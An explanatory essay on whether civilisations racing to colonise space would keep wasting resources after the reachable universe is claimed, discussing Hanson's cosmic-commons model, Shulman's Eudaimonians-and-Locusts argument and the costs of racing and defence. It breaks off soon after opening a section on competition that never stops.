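# Does wasteful competition over the cosmos end once the reachable universe has been claimed?

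## What the question asks and how the losses are counted

Civilisations that spread through space would want stars and galaxies for their matter and energy. If several spread at once, they would want the same ones, and they might use up some of that matter and energy competing for them, by building faster craft and weapons and guarding what they already hold. Economists and philosophers have argued about this possibility since at least the late 1990s. They disagree about how much the rivals would waste and when the waste would stop. The waste may come only from the race for unclaimed territory and end when everything within reach has an owner. Or the owners may go on arming, threatening and raiding one another for as long as they have resources left.

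In the simplest case, two civilisations of equal strength have a fixed number of unclaimed galaxies between them. Each sends out probes, which are self-replicating craft that settle a star system, grow a colony and build more craft there. No treaty assigns the galaxies in advance, so whoever reaches one first gets it. *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), calls such unowned resources the cosmic commons, and most later arguments start from its model of selection among colonists at the frontier. The frontier phase lasts as long as a craft can still reach and take unclaimed stars or galaxies. The settled phase begins once every reachable system has an owner. Each civilisation cares how much remains after both phases for its original purpose, such as supporting happy lives, gaining scientific knowledge or building monuments.

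### A finite stock, spent once

Physics limits what the rivals can fight over. Nothing travels faster than light, and the space between distant galaxies is expanding at an increasing rate. A light signal sent today toward a sufficiently distant galaxy will never arrive, because the remaining distance grows faster than the light can cross it. Astronomers call the limiting distance the event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines it as the distance light can travel between now and the end of the universe, and it exists only where expansion accelerates.

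Spacecraft travel slower than light, so they can reach fewer galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) shows that a spacecraft that maintains a constant fraction of light speed can cover that same fraction of light's maximum distance. At half the speed of light, it can cover half the distance and reach about one eighth of the galaxies, because volume grows as the cube of distance. The reachable universe, meaning the galaxies that a spacecraft launched now could ever arrive at, is therefore smaller than the region inside the event horizon, which Ord estimates contains about 20 billion galaxies.

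Within that region, usable energy is the scarce resource. Energy never disappears, but it degrades. Once a star has fused its hydrogen and the light has spread out into cold space, nobody can do any more work with it. In the 2019 essay *Unending Winter Is Coming*, Hanson uses the physicists' term negentropy for what runs out. It measures roughly how far matter and energy still are from that exhausted state. Life on Earth has lived mostly on a steady flow of sunlight, which continues after even a ruinous war, so survivors can rebuild. A civilisation able to take stars apart draws on the stock itself, and nothing replaces the energy it uses up in a conflict.

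The share of resources lost depends on what the civilisations can use. Ord estimates that less than 0.1% of stars' mass ever leaves them as starlight, whereas matter that falls into a black hole through the disc of gas around it gives up 5.7% of its mass as light. Suppose two rivals let all the starlight in their territory go to waste while they race. They have lost everything if they can live only on starlight, but less than 2% of what they could have had if they have learned to feed matter to black holes. To judge a claim that a race would burn up the stars, we therefore need to know how much the civilisations could have used in total.

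### Race cost and standing cost

Let *b* be the race cost, the share of all reachable resources that rivals use up in competing for unclaimed territory. They pay it once. Let *s* be the standing cost, the share of the remaining resources that they go on spending against one another after settlement. The share left for valued ends is then

(1 − *b*)(1 − *s*).

The terms multiply because the standing loss applies only to what remains after the race. If *b* and *s* are both 40%, the rivals keep 36% of the stock (60% of 60%), not the 20% they would keep if both losses were subtracted from the original stock.

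Only the extra resources that a civilisation uses on travel or safety because of rivalry belong in *b* or *s*. A civilisation alone in the universe would still build fast probes, since speed brings more galaxies within reach, and would still shield its colonies against meteorites. The extra will often be hard to separate out, because the same engine that reaches more galaxies also helps to beat rivals to them.

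Land rushes on Earth involved something like the race cost. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* uses the timing and location of more than 73,000 homestead claims, from five land rushes and one lottery, to study how people behave when free land goes to whoever arrives first. Settlers raced faster where the land was better or racing was cheaper, and what they spent on speed offset part of the land's value. The comparison is limited because settlers did not use up the land they were racing for in order to reach it, whereas an expanding civilisation takes its fuel from the territory it already holds, which is part of the same finite stock.

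The numbers in the following examples are chosen for convenience, since nobody has measured *b* or *s*. Suppose a ruinous race uses up 40% of the stock (*b* = 40%) and a perfect peace follows (*s* = 0). The rivals have 60% of the stock left. If the race instead uses up only 1% (*b* = 1%), but an armed peace then takes 40% of what remains (*s* = 40%), they have 0.99 × 0.60, or 59.4%. A civilisation that cared only about what it could finally use would hardly mind which of these histories it got. A one-time loss can therefore be about as large as a permanent one. The permanent loss is limited because, even if two of every five units of energy go to the guards for ever, the other three still go to something better.

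The loss is worse if rivalry keeps destroying the stock itself. Suppose it destroys 1% of what remains in every period, where a period might be a million years or the interval between two wars. After 100 periods, about 37% of the stock remains (0.99^100), so *s* in the notation above is about 63%. Half the stock is gone by the 69th period and more than 99% by the 500th, and *s* keeps approaching 100%.

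A loss that recurs for ever can stay small in total if it shrinks fast enough. If the fraction destroyed again starts at 1% but halves each period, the total loss over endless time is about 2%. The loss also depends on how quickly the civilisations use the stock. If they put 9% of the remaining stock to good use in each period while rivalry destroys 1%, nine tenths of the stock is eventually used well, because most of it is used before rivalry can destroy it.

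Using resources up quickly can also be wasteful, though. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic argue that a joule yields more computation as the universe cools, by a factor of up to 10³⁰, so a civilisation that wants as much computation as possible should gather its materials and then wait. (Ord notes that other physicists have questioned the usefulness of this strategy.) If the argument is right, burning a tenth of the stock early reduces the eventual total by only a tenth, since the rest can be saved. Rivals who dare not wait lose far more. In a 2019 essay, Hanson gives a reason why they might not dare: a neighbour who suddenly runs at full speed can do great damage before those running slowly can respond, so everyone has to run fast enough to keep watch. The resulting loss belongs in *s* even if none of the energy goes into weapons, because rivalry forces the haste.

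### Waste and displacement

The formula gives the amount of resources that survives, but not who holds them or how the holders use them. Discussions of competition in space often treat these as one question.

Some losses are ones that every party would prefer to avoid. In another invented example, the two civilisations each get half the galaxies if both hold back. If only one races, it uses up 10% of the total and wins four fifths of the rest, leaving it with 72% and its neighbour with 18%. If both race, they use up 20% and get 40% each. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does (72% against 50%, or 40% against 18%). Yet both would prefer 50% to 40%, so an agreement that both could trust would leave each better off. Arms races and overfishing have the same structure. So does Wei Dai's argument in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* that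 colonising space is closer to a tragedy of the commons than to dividing a fixed sum.

Suppose the rivals burn no resources, and one ends up with 90% of the galaxies because it copies itself faster or has fewer scruples. Both losses in the formula are zero, so it gives 100%. The smaller civilisation will still feel that something has gone badly wrong, since nine tenths of the universe is now used for ends it doesn't care about. This is displacement of one set of values by a more competitive one. Redividing the galaxies cannot make both sides better off, because one side can gain only what the other loses.

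In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) describes two ways one kind of agent can outcompete another. It may take the others' resources until they die out, or the others may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of total wealth steadily falls. The losers he describes are agents who have kept consciousness and still value things like art and friendship for their own sake. He considers even the milder outcome a disaster, because their competitors use resources that could have gone to more meaningful purposes. Later in the paper, Bostrom lists different losses, which come from open conflict over resources and would hurt the winners too: spending on protection and armaments, casualties, collateral damage and missed chances to collaborate. In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also distinguishes this kind of waste from displacement.

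In practice, there is a trade-off between waste and displacement. If a civilisation's share of the settled universe is *a*, it has *a*(1 − *b*)(1 − *s*) left for its own ends. A half share with no waste leaves it 50%, while a nine-tenths share after a race that burned 40% leaves it 54%. A civilisation that expects to win may therefore prefer the wasteful race to an equal, peaceful split, and will want more than half before it agrees not to race.

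One kind of agent, called a locust in this debate, does not fit neatly on either side of the line. A locust values fast expansion and consumption for their own sake and wants nothing else from resources. When it burns a galaxy to gain a little speed, only its neighbours regard the galaxy as wasted, so this is not a loss that every party would prefer to avoid. The burnt galaxy still counts towards *b* if "valued ends" means ends other than the burning.

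### The answers on offer

The waste may end once everything reachable has been claimed. In a talk for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin reasons that a mature civilisation can hold its galaxy with so much less effort than an attacker would need to take it that conquest is never worthwhile. Ownership would then depend almost entirely on a relatively brief settlement phase, and little would be wasted in the long run. The standing cost would be near zero, whatever the race cost was, but not quite zero, because his defenders still maintain sensor networks, scattered habitats and the means to strike back.

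Hanson's 2019 essay suggests that wasteful competition would continue after the reachable universe has been claimed. Hanson expects our descendants to fail to coordinate on the scale of the universe, fight a huge war every so often, and spend a non-trivial fraction of their accessible resources preparing for the next one. If this is right, it hardly matters whether the original race wasted few resources.

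The waste may never have been large. Anders Sandberg asks in *Space races* (2018) whether spending much of the available resources on expansion is rational, or whether even very aggressive expanders would leave a great deal for consumption. Hanson's 1998 model has short hops between settlements and many generations of colonists, which gives selection plenty of time to favour those who use the most resources. Sandberg contrasts it with a model of long-range colonisation that needs limited resources and only a few generations, but adds that this model does not optimise for speed and that internal competition might change the strategy. If both losses turned out to be tiny, it would matter little when the waste stops.

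In all three answers, physics and strategy together determine *b* and *s*. But these quantities may instead depend on rules that the rivals make early, by treaty or through the design of their probes. Bostrom imagines the survivors of a war over resources reaching a lasting peace by committing permanently and verifiably to a single alliance, a route he calls a "costly and risky detour". Forming the same alliance before the war would have avoided it. An alliance formed before launch would also be easier to police, because its founders would have to bind only a handful of probes rather than every colony those probes later plant, some of them millions of light years away.

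## Hanson's model of a race through space

Hanson wrote *Burning the Cosmic Commons* to explain why the stars near us look untouched, even though civilisations elsewhere may have had billions of years to spread. One survey of 230 nearby sun-like stars found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1% of each star's light. Astronomers had mostly explained this emptiness by guessing at the character of advanced societies. Some thought these societies would fill every niche, and others thought they would outgrow expansion. Hanson instead asked which colonists would still be at the front after a long race. They would be the ones whose behaviour kept them there, and someone who knew what travel requires could work out much of that behaviour without knowing anything else about them.

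### What the model assumes

In the model, colonisation spreads outward from a single origin. Each colony launches probes, which Hanson calls seeds, and each probe flies past many nearer stars or other sites before it lands. Whoever lands first gets the site. Colonists want different things, either from the start or through mutation, and each colony can act on its own wishes. Everyone has the same technology, which never improves. The race lasts for many generations, long enough for even a slight advantage in speed to matter.

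Hanson also assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to a site before reaching it. Wei Dai questioned this on a mailing list in March 1998, proposing that colonists could police one another and attack the descendants of anyone who broke the rules. Hanson answered that property rights would, if anything, slow colonisation. People who ignored them would get ahead, and the resources needed to catch them would rise roughly exponentially with their lead. By the time anyone arrived to punish them, their probes would have left for elsewhere. Dai also suggested that colonists of common descent might respect one another's claims, which would confine the race to the borders between families and perhaps leave the interiors of their territories alone. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said that someone would have to build a model to find out.

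Even clever colonists are caught in the trap, because each does better by racing. In a later exchange on the same list, Hanson (2000) compared them to firms that would all profit from keeping prices high but secretly undercut one another.

The assumption that colonists vary fails if a single authority shapes them all. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 essay about our descendants a million years from now, Hanson imagines a strong central government that keeps every colonist to nearly the same personality for that whole time. Colonisation could then go as slowly as those colonists wanted. The government would have to take control early, while the home system is still growing quickly and can send richer and more advanced fleets after anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth at home slows, colonists who are far enough away and moving fast enough are out of the government's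 reach.

Hanson's model assumes that technology stays fixed, even though the race might last billions of years. He defended this assumption by arguing that physics limits technology, and that even at current rates of progress we should get very close to those limits within a thousand years. The model also allows some kinds of progress. If inventors near the centre broadcast their discoveries outward at the speed of light, every colonist gets them and nobody gains an advantage.

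### The fastest lineage that can replace itself

Hanson first works out how many new colonies a colony can expect to found. Let *T* be the time from one landing to the next generation's landing, *x* the distance between the two sites, and *v* the speed of the probes. The flight takes *x*/*v*, which leaves the colony *T* − *x*/*v* to grow before it launches probes. If it then has resources *R* left after building a launch facility, and each probe requires resources *C*, it can launch *R*/*C* probes.

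Most of them will die on the way, because they hit dust or cosmic rays or because something inside them breaks. *A* is the number that have to set out for one to arrive, on average, and it grows with distance. The expected number of arrivals is

*G* = *R*(*T* − *x*/*v*) / (*C* · *A*).

*R* is a function of how long the colony has grown, which is the quantity in the bracket. Both *C* and *A* depend on the probes' speed and hardness, Hanson's term for how well they can withstand impacts.

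At the very front of the wave nearly every site is still free, so every probe that arrives can found a colony. Colonists there choose the distance, timing, speed and hardness that give

the largest *x*/*T* for which *G* ≥ 1.

The ratio *x*/*T* is the speed at which a lineage advances, counting the time it spends growing at each stop. The condition on *G* ensures that the lineage at least replaces itself, since otherwise it dies out however fast it advances.

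To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose probes fly at half the speed of light and nine out of ten fail in every ten light-years. A colony can build 10 probes after a century of growth, 1,000 after two centuries, 10,000 after three and 20,000 after four. In each case it sends them as far as it can while still expecting one to survive.

| Years of growth | Probes launched | Length of hop (light-years) | Years in flight | Speed of advance (share of light speed) |
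|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 8.3% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 30 | 60 | 11.5% |
| 300 | 10,000 | 40 | 80 | 10.5% |
| 400 | 20,000 | 43 | 86 | 8.8% |

A colony that launches probes after two centuries wins the race. One that launches earlier has too few probes to risk a long hop, and one that launches later gains little distance for the extra wait. The winning colony launches when its growth has begun to slow, from a hundredfold in the second century to tenfold in the third. Hanson proves more generally that if probes are lost at a constant rate per unit of distance, colonists at the leading edge never launch before local growth starts to slow.

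The colony loses 999 of its 1,000 probes, although it could have aimed at sites 20 light-years away, where ten probes would arrive and its descendants would multiply tenfold in every generation. But they would advance only 20 light-years every 240 years, or 8.3% of light speed. By the time a rival lineage using the longer hop had covered 1,000 light-years, one using the shorter hop would have covered about 720 and would find the best sites ahead occupied.

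The same reasoning applies to any lineage at the front that expects more than one survivor per colony. It could give up some of those survivors for speed by launching a little sooner or flying a little farther. If any of its members do so and don't die out, their descendants eventually become the new front. This trade stops helping only when *G* has fallen to 1, so at a stable leading edge each colony founds one other on average. Hanson's 2008 essay compares this to a plant that scatters thousands of seeds, of which on average one grows up to scatter its own.

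In the invented example, a civilisation with no rivals could take the 20-light-year hop and lose about 100 probes for each new colony, whereas one in the race uses 1,000. Competition also makes a colony willing to put more resources into each probe. If better shielding halved the death rate per light-year, about one probe in 32 would survive the 30-light-year trip, so the colony would accept probes that each took up to 32 times the resources to build. The acceptable increase is far larger for longer and deadlier hops. In Hanson's own illustration, a trillion ordinary probes are worth no more than a million that can penetrate twice as far.

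### Behind the front

Most colonists sooner or later fall behind the leading edge through bad luck, such as a delayed launch or a probe having to use a site slightly worse than the best one. Hanson wanted to know what happens to these colonists because most of the colonised volume will eventually lie far behind the frontier, and they might be the ones living there.

Their main difficulty is congestion. A probe that arrives safely may find the site already occupied, so the expected number of new colonies falls from *G* to *G* times the chance that the site is free. Colonists respond by staying longer at each stop, sending out more probes, accepting kinds of site that the leaders ignored, and devoting more resources to finding out which sites are still open. In the 2008 essay, they also devote resources to fighting and defence. All this lets them leave more descendants per colony than the leaders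 do, but on average each generation falls further behind.

Even so, they keep chasing the front. A lineage that gives up easily after a setback leaves few descendants near the front, so an intense race selects for colonists who treat every setback as temporary. The 2008 essay describes them as fond of risk, willing to trade a safe middling speed for a gamble between a much higher and a much lower one, since only the higher speed could get them back to the front.

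Hal Finney objected on the mailing list that selection does not act on colonies that have fallen too far behind ever to return. Hanson replied that people trapped in a submarine on the sea floor with no prospect of rescue would still try to get out, because evolution favoured ancestors who kept trying when things seemed hopeless. The analogy holds if colonists inherit a permanent drive to move forward. But colonists who could calculate that the frontier was out of reach, and who wanted anything else at all, would have no reason to keep trying to reach it.

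The race might also reward some cooperation. Hanson (2008) suggests that related colonists could form "threads", long corridors of space in which each group keeps outsiders away and keeps its own probes from aiming at the same site. Congestion would then hurt them only along the edges of the corridor. Threads that did this well would slowly take over more of the frontier, so selection for speed would remove part of the waste.

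The race uses up the resources that let a colony grow quickly. Stragglers in a hurry pass over any resource that offers growth below a certain rate. In a 1999 message, Hanson gave the example of probes that grow faster on comets than on asteroids. A region they had passed through might have plenty of asteroids and hardly any comets. Capturing most of a star's light, or extracting much of its mass, may take too long to be worthwhile for a racer. In the 1998 paper, Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched.

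The word "burning" is a little misleading as a description of the model's predictions, since Hanson offers the race as an explanation for a sky full of unused resources. Colonists might have passed through long ago and left the stars shining because starlight didn't help them.

### Who fills the interior?

If everyone capable of leaving has left, the region behind the front should contain wreckage, abandoned colonies and an occasional untouched site. Several of Hanson's correspondents found this hard to believe, since life usually spreads into any available room. Hanson agreed that every niche probably fills eventually, but this requires colonists who want to stop and settle, and a long race produces colonists who don't. He guessed in 2000 that the settlers would come mainly from slower waves that left the same origin after the first.

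One reason to look elsewhere for settlers is that colonists at the frontier deal with little except varying amounts of dead matter, so they have little need for the adaptability that creatures develop by living among other creatures. If probes have to be small, Hanson thought, selection might remove resource-intensive extras such as sexual reproduction and "a memory of human desires".

However, slower waves take a long time to fill space. A second wave moving at 79% of the first's speed has filled only about half as much space (0.79³ ≈ 0.49) at any given time. Hanson couldn't say how much slower the second wave would be.

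In a section of the 2008 essay called "Staying Behind", Hanson identifies a quicker source of settlers, the racers themselves. He argues that a lineage can stay at the front for a long time even if it occasionally diverts a tiny fraction of its resources at sites the front passed long ago. Those resources had almost no chance of helping anyone catch up, so diverting them barely slows the lineage, and selection works only weakly against the habit. The 1998 paper had already shown that under some conditions a racing colony does best to keep a little capital growing at the old site after the main launch. The people left with that capital still want to get away in the 1998 paper, but in the later essay some of them give up on the frontier and settle where they are.

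Very few colonists need to stay behind. If a handful remain at every site, they can develop all the sites quickly. If they remain at only a few scattered sites, those colonies grow until they can send probes to the deserted sites around them, which takes only a bit longer. Either way, developed colonies fill the dead region.

Finally, Hanson assumes that conquering even a moderately developed site takes far more resources than the site is worth to the conqueror. The first people to settle down can then repel invaders indefinitely, and the population of a region long after the front has passed depends on choices its first colonists made as they went through.

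In Hanson's model, a lineage's share of the interior depends on its share of the leading edge multiplied by the fraction of sites where it left people willing to stay, defend themselves and spread to deserted neighbours. Suppose one lineage makes up 90% of the leading edge but leaves such people at one site in a thousand, while another makes up the remaining 10% and leaves them at one site in ten. The products are 0.09% and 1%, so if both begin settling at the same time, the second lineage ends up with about 92% of the interior. It would gain even more by starting earlier, since more of the neighbouring sites would be empty.

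This limits how much we can learn about the future from the race. Competition determines the behaviour of colonists at the front in some detail, but it determines little about the settlers, who exist in spite of it. Hanson writes that the settlers' way of life could be almost arbitrary, and might depend on unforeseeable details of how colonists' behaviour is encoded. So a race that rewards only speed can be followed by an interior full of people who value something else. The race would constrain them only in that they would have to live on what the racers left.

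### The conditions on the quiet interior

In this picture, ongoing competition uses few resources, but only because Hanson assumes that invasion isn't worthwhile. In 1998 he gives each site to the first probe to land there and ignores any differences in the resources needed to defend it. In the 2008 essay he states explicitly that travel between sites takes so many resources that seizing an occupied one would usually not be worthwhile, even for very patient invaders. He doesn't derive this from the physics of weapons or engines in either work. If the assumption is wrong, the first settlers don't necessarily keep their sites, and the weighting no longer predicts who holds the interior.

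Hanson leaves open the possibility that destroying a distant site and the people on it might take few resources, even if conquest takes many. Weapons that did this would give the attacker no resources, so someone who wanted only resources would have little reason to fire them, but their existence could still leave everyone with fewer resources. Hanson notes that if such weapons were fast and effective, probes and colonies at the front might try harder to hide and to choose unpredictable destinations. Hiding would presumably be harder for settlers who have stopped moving. In a 2022 post, which Panickssery reproduces in *Our Future*, Hanson describes conditions, including too small an advantage for defence, in which arming the borders between alien civilisations might waste most of the available resources.

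Hanson's model also leaves out later selection among the settlers. The stay-put strategies of the first settlers govern a region "for a long time", but eventually selection might favour some ways of staying put over others. Hanson mentions this in a sentence and puts it beyond the scope of the essay. This is a large omission, because such selection could lead settlers to spend resources on competition again in places where the race ended long before.

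The essay also doesn't describe a universe with no frontier left. After a million years, colonists limited by the speed of light can have travelled at most a million light-years, and the Andromeda galaxy is about two and a half million light-years away. The race is therefore still going on beyond the settlers in the interior. Their case shows that wasteful competition can subside in one region while it continues in another. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes the waste ends when the last sites are claimed, but the essay doesn't follow the colonists to that point.

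Hanson puts at least a 5% chance on his assumptions, taken together, applying well to at least 5% of our descendants. Read literally, that commits him only to an expected share of at least 0.25%. He also recommends the analysis as a simple baseline to compare other scenarios against. Most later writers have used it that way, and have argued about which assumptions to change.

### The missing number

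Hanson's model gives no figure for the resources the race would use up. It describes only the general shape of the main factors, such as that resources grow with time and that more probes die on longer trips. That is enough to prove that one probe per colony survives at the front, but not to determine whether the colony launched ten probes or ten trillion, a range the 2008 essay leaves open. In October 2000, Hanson asked the mailing list for anyone who liked engineering calculations to make first estimates of how quickly a colony's resources could grow, what resources probes of different speeds and hardness would require, and how many would die.

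Even with good answers to those questions, one could not calculate the race cost from the model without also knowing how large *R* is compared with everything else at the site. *R* counts only the resources that a colony can turn into probes in the time it is willing to wait. A lineage might use all of *R* at every stop and still leave nearly all the mass of each star in place, or *R* might be most of what anyone could ever use.

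## The case that the waste ends with the frontier

In Hanson's model, colonists who care about anything besides speed survive only because selection doesn't remove them completely. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, was much more optimistic about such colonists in a 2012 blog post. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations in an otherwise empty universe that start colonising at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand their territory as fast as possible, and their colonies produce little welfare and may even produce misery. If the Locusts' single-mindedness lets them take nearly everything, the universe will contain almost nothing of value. If the two civilisations split it evenly without waste, the outcome will be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had settled it alone.

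Shulman expects something close to the even split, because the Eudaimonians can expand at very nearly the Locusts' speed until their probes reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then turn resources into happy lives. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay on which values help a civilisation expand, calls this the "convergent preemptive colonization argument", because civilisations with very different goals would all start by grabbing territory. Carlsmith discusses a more general version, the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with any final goal can copy their rivals' winning strategy and so keep their share.

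If this is right, most civilisations would race only to have more to use afterwards. Once nothing is left to claim, they would have no reason to keep burning resources for speed.

### The weight of the instructions

Unlike a Locust probe, a Eudaimonian probe has to carry instructions for what to do after the race. Shulman argues that these would add almost nothing to its mass. Any self-replicating probe needs software to guide it, charts of the sky and a library of technology, which might come to many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to create happy lives later might add a billionth to that. The probe also needs engines, fuel, shielding and manufacturing equipment. If the data make up a thousandth of its mass, the instructions add a trillionth to the total.

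Shulman's illustrative figure for the loss of speed is also one in a trillion. By the time the Locusts have covered 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians are 0.01 light-years behind, a gap they would cross in less than four days at close to the speed of light.

The probe would lose an even smaller fraction of its launch speed than it gains in mass. With the same launch energy, a trillionth more mass reduces a slow probe's speed by half a trillionth, and that of a probe at 87% of light speed by only a sixth of a trillionth. The size of the probe matters more. Sandberg's *Space races* lists three payload masses from earlier work: 500 tons, 30 grams and just under a millionth of a gram. If storing one bit takes 100 carbon atoms, a gigabyte of instructions weighs about half a trillionth as much as the 30-gram payload, so Shulman's figure holds up. The same gigabyte would add about two parts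 in 100,000 to the smallest payload, which is far too much. A single exabyte of charts and technology would weigh 20,000 times as much as that payload, so a probe that small would need a much shorter library and instructions.

The probe could also leave without full instructions. Shulman suggests that it might carry only a directive to obey orders that follow behind the frontier. This would save time before launch, which matters more here than saving weight. *Space races* calculates that over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one part in a billion is worth waiting a year for. By the same arithmetic, if the Eudaimonians spent a year before launch debating what makes a life happy, they would lose about 100 times as much ground as they would from the weight of the full instructions. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk worries that a rush to launch could put those who want to reflect at a disadvantage.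 With probes that await orders, the Eudaimonians can launch immediately and hold the debate afterwards.

### How far a small handicap can grow

Even a tiny handicap would be decisive in a large enough universe. Over a trillion trillion light-years, a penalty of one in a trillion would leave the Eudaimonians a trillion light-years behind. Long before then, the Locusts would have surrounded them and taken almost everything else. Shulman answers that cosmic expansion puts galaxies more than a few billion light-years away out of reach, so the race ends before the gap can matter. *Space races* puts the limit at about 15 billion light-years, even for a craft travelling at the speed of light.

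Suppose two civilisations start 10 light-years apart, as in one of Shulman's examples, and launch at the same time into evenly spread galaxies. Each has a lead of up to 10 light-years on the side facing away from its rival. The slower civilisation wins a site only where this lead is greater than the distance it has fallen behind on the way.

| Speed handicap | Ground lost over 15 billion light-years | Slower civilisation's share of galaxies |
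|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 0.015 light-years | 49.9% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1.5 light-years | 44% |
| 1 in a billion | 15 light-years | 4% |
| 1 in 100 million | 150 light-years | 0.004% |

(If *g* is the ground lost at the outer edge divided by the distance between the two homes, the share is 1/2 − 3*g*/8 for *g* up to 1, and 1/(8*g*³) beyond that.)

The Eudaimonians are safe with the handicap in Shulman's example, but they would lose nearly everything if it were a thousand times larger, which would still be only one in a billion. That leaves less room for error than his example suggests.

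But the calculation leaves out luck. Shulman points out that stars are unevenly spaced and that probes run into meteorites and radiation from supernovae. If these shift arrival times by centuries, a gap of 15 light-years will rarely decide who lands first, and each side's share moves back towards half. A head start of 15 years would also make up for the one-in-a-billion handicap. And if dust and radiation set a top speed that both civilisations can reach, neither can outpace the other by spending more.

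The slower side can lose everything if it has no region of its own to expand into and luck plays no part. In the simplest case in *Space races*, two groups start from the same place and each can see what the other is doing. The richer group sends identical probes to the same targets at slightly higher speed and takes them all, however small its advantage.

### When burning stops paying

The Locusts could also burn resources that the Eudaimonians would rather keep, which is a bigger worry than the weight of the instructions. Shulman imagines Locust machines taking whole solar systems apart to build rockets with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of catching up with the frontier. They might dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes, so that they can send the leaders advice that briefly makes them a trillionth faster. Carlsmith's example is burning a galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next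 one. He says even a civilisation that wanted only paperclips would think this crazy, since it needs the galaxy to make paperclips.

But the Eudaimonians would also burn resources if doing so left them with more in the end. Suppose burning one galaxy wins a lineage 1% more of the galaxies still ahead of it. If a million are ahead, the lineage gains 10,000 galaxies by burning one, so the Eudaimonians should do it. They should stop by the time only 50 are ahead, because burning one would then gain them only half a galaxy. Once no galaxies are left to claim, burning one gains nothing.

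The Locusts keep burning galaxies and may end up with more territory as a result. But whenever the Eudaimonians decline to burn a galaxy, they expect to lose less than one galaxy by sparing it. So they end up with more to use than if they had copied the Locusts to the end, provided the Locusts can't use their extra territory to seize the rest.

Geometry also limits the waste, because most galaxies are far from where the race starts. If galaxies are evenly spread, almost half lie in the outer fifth of the radius, and a race that consumed every galaxy in the inner half of the radius would still leave seven eighths of the total. Colonies near the outer edge have few sites ahead of them, so they have little reason to burn resources on the race.

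Colonies behind the front also lose the ability to help it, and they lose it sooner the faster the front moves. If a colony sends a message a million years after a front has passed at 99% of light speed, the message catches up with the front about 100 million light-years from the colony. At 99.99%, it catches up after about 10 billion light-years, when the race is nearly over.

This explains why burning would stop, but not how much would be gone by then. The Eudaimonians would think it worthwhile to burn half a galaxy to keep a whole one from the Locusts. Two civilisations that both wanted happy lives might reason the same way about each other, and much of what they burnt would then only move galaxies from one to the other.

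### Hanson's reply

Hanson largely agreed in the comments under the post. He wrote that a civilisation with a large share of the initial frontier can get a large share of whatever remains unburnt, if it first competes as aggressively as everyone else. It must also keep each site's resources available for the race until that site has fallen too far behind to make much difference. This would take a great deal of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

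Hanson also pointed to his 2008 discussion of colonists who stay behind. Unlike those colonists, Shulman's probes settle down because their makers planned it. If the plan works at every site, a civilisation that starts with half the frontier can expect to hold about half the interior.

In Hanson's version, the Eudaimonians can also start living happily much earlier. Shulman has them wait billions of years, until their probes reach the farthest galaxies. Hanson's condition would let each colony start once it could no longer help the frontier advance. Wasteful racing would then end region by region, starting near home, long before the last galaxy was claimed.

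Another commenter was more doubtful and asked who would build such probes, since the builders would gain nothing personally from happy lives in distant galaxies. Shulman answered that launching the first probes would require an enormous mobilisation of resources, and that pure replicators are not an exciting cause. Probes with a purpose could promise people at home scientific information, defence and perhaps materials from nearby systems.

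The same commenter objected that the argument assumes colonies can defend their sites efficiently. Otherwise they would have to put everything into attack and defence just to survive. Shulman thought the distances between stars would help defenders, but he conceded that the need for defence might spoil very slow plans, such as spreading computation over trillions of years to exploit a cooling universe. A civilisation under threat could still use its resources quickly.

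In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman said he still didn't know whether attack or defence would win. An attacker has to use vast resources to move its forces across huge distances, while the defender's are already in place. But even a very inefficient attack might be worthwhile if it used up a thousand years of a star's output and won a star that would shine for another billion years.

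### The premises

The Eudaimonians end up with *a*(1 − *b*)(1 − *s*), where *a* is their share of the territory, *b* is the race cost and *s* is the standing cost. The argument about the weight of the instructions concerns only *a*. If both sides burnt 90% of everything on the way, the Eudaimonians would be as competitive as the Locusts but would have only half of the remaining tenth. The wider claim, that the waste ends early enough to leave most of the universe for good use, depends on four premises.

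This argument depends on the frontier closing. If there were always new territory to claim, the time to stop racing might never come, and the small handicap would keep growing.

Every colony must still have the instructions when its turn comes, and must follow them although nobody nearby can force it to. Even rare copying errors would add up over many generations, though Shulman expects error-correcting codes to make serious ones extremely unlikely. The Eudaimonians must also be willing to race. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, which calls Shulman's case "far from unassailable", gives the example of agents who would object to causing "space pollution". Such agents couldn't copy the Locusts even for a while without doing something they think is wrong.

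The waste ends with the frontier only if defence takes few resources, particularly against Locusts. *Space races* assumes that nobody can take claimed territory, partly because defenders could destroy their resources rather than surrender them, leaving the invader with a loss. Sandberg notes that this deters only invaders who want the resources. Locusts want expansion for its own sake, so making an attack unprofitable might not be enough, and the Eudaimonians would have to be able to stop it. Carlsmith adds that Locusts might enjoy building weapons, in which case no treaty could end an arms race with them. One commenter on his talk gives about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in most respects, and estimates that leaving Locusts unchecked would lose perhaps 20% of the future's expected value.

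Finally, the race has to waste only a modest amount of resources. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) calls the size of this waste "pretty unclear", since it depends on whether anyone could harvest most of a star's energy quickly enough to use it in the race. If this is the only premise that fails, Shulman is still right that the waste ends with the frontier, but the Eudaimonians may have little left to turn into happy lives.

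## The case that competition never stops

Shulman's argument gives rivals a reason to stop racing once nothing is left to claim, but not a reason to leave one another's territory alone. Several writers expect the pressure to outdo one's neighbours to continue after everything has been claimed.

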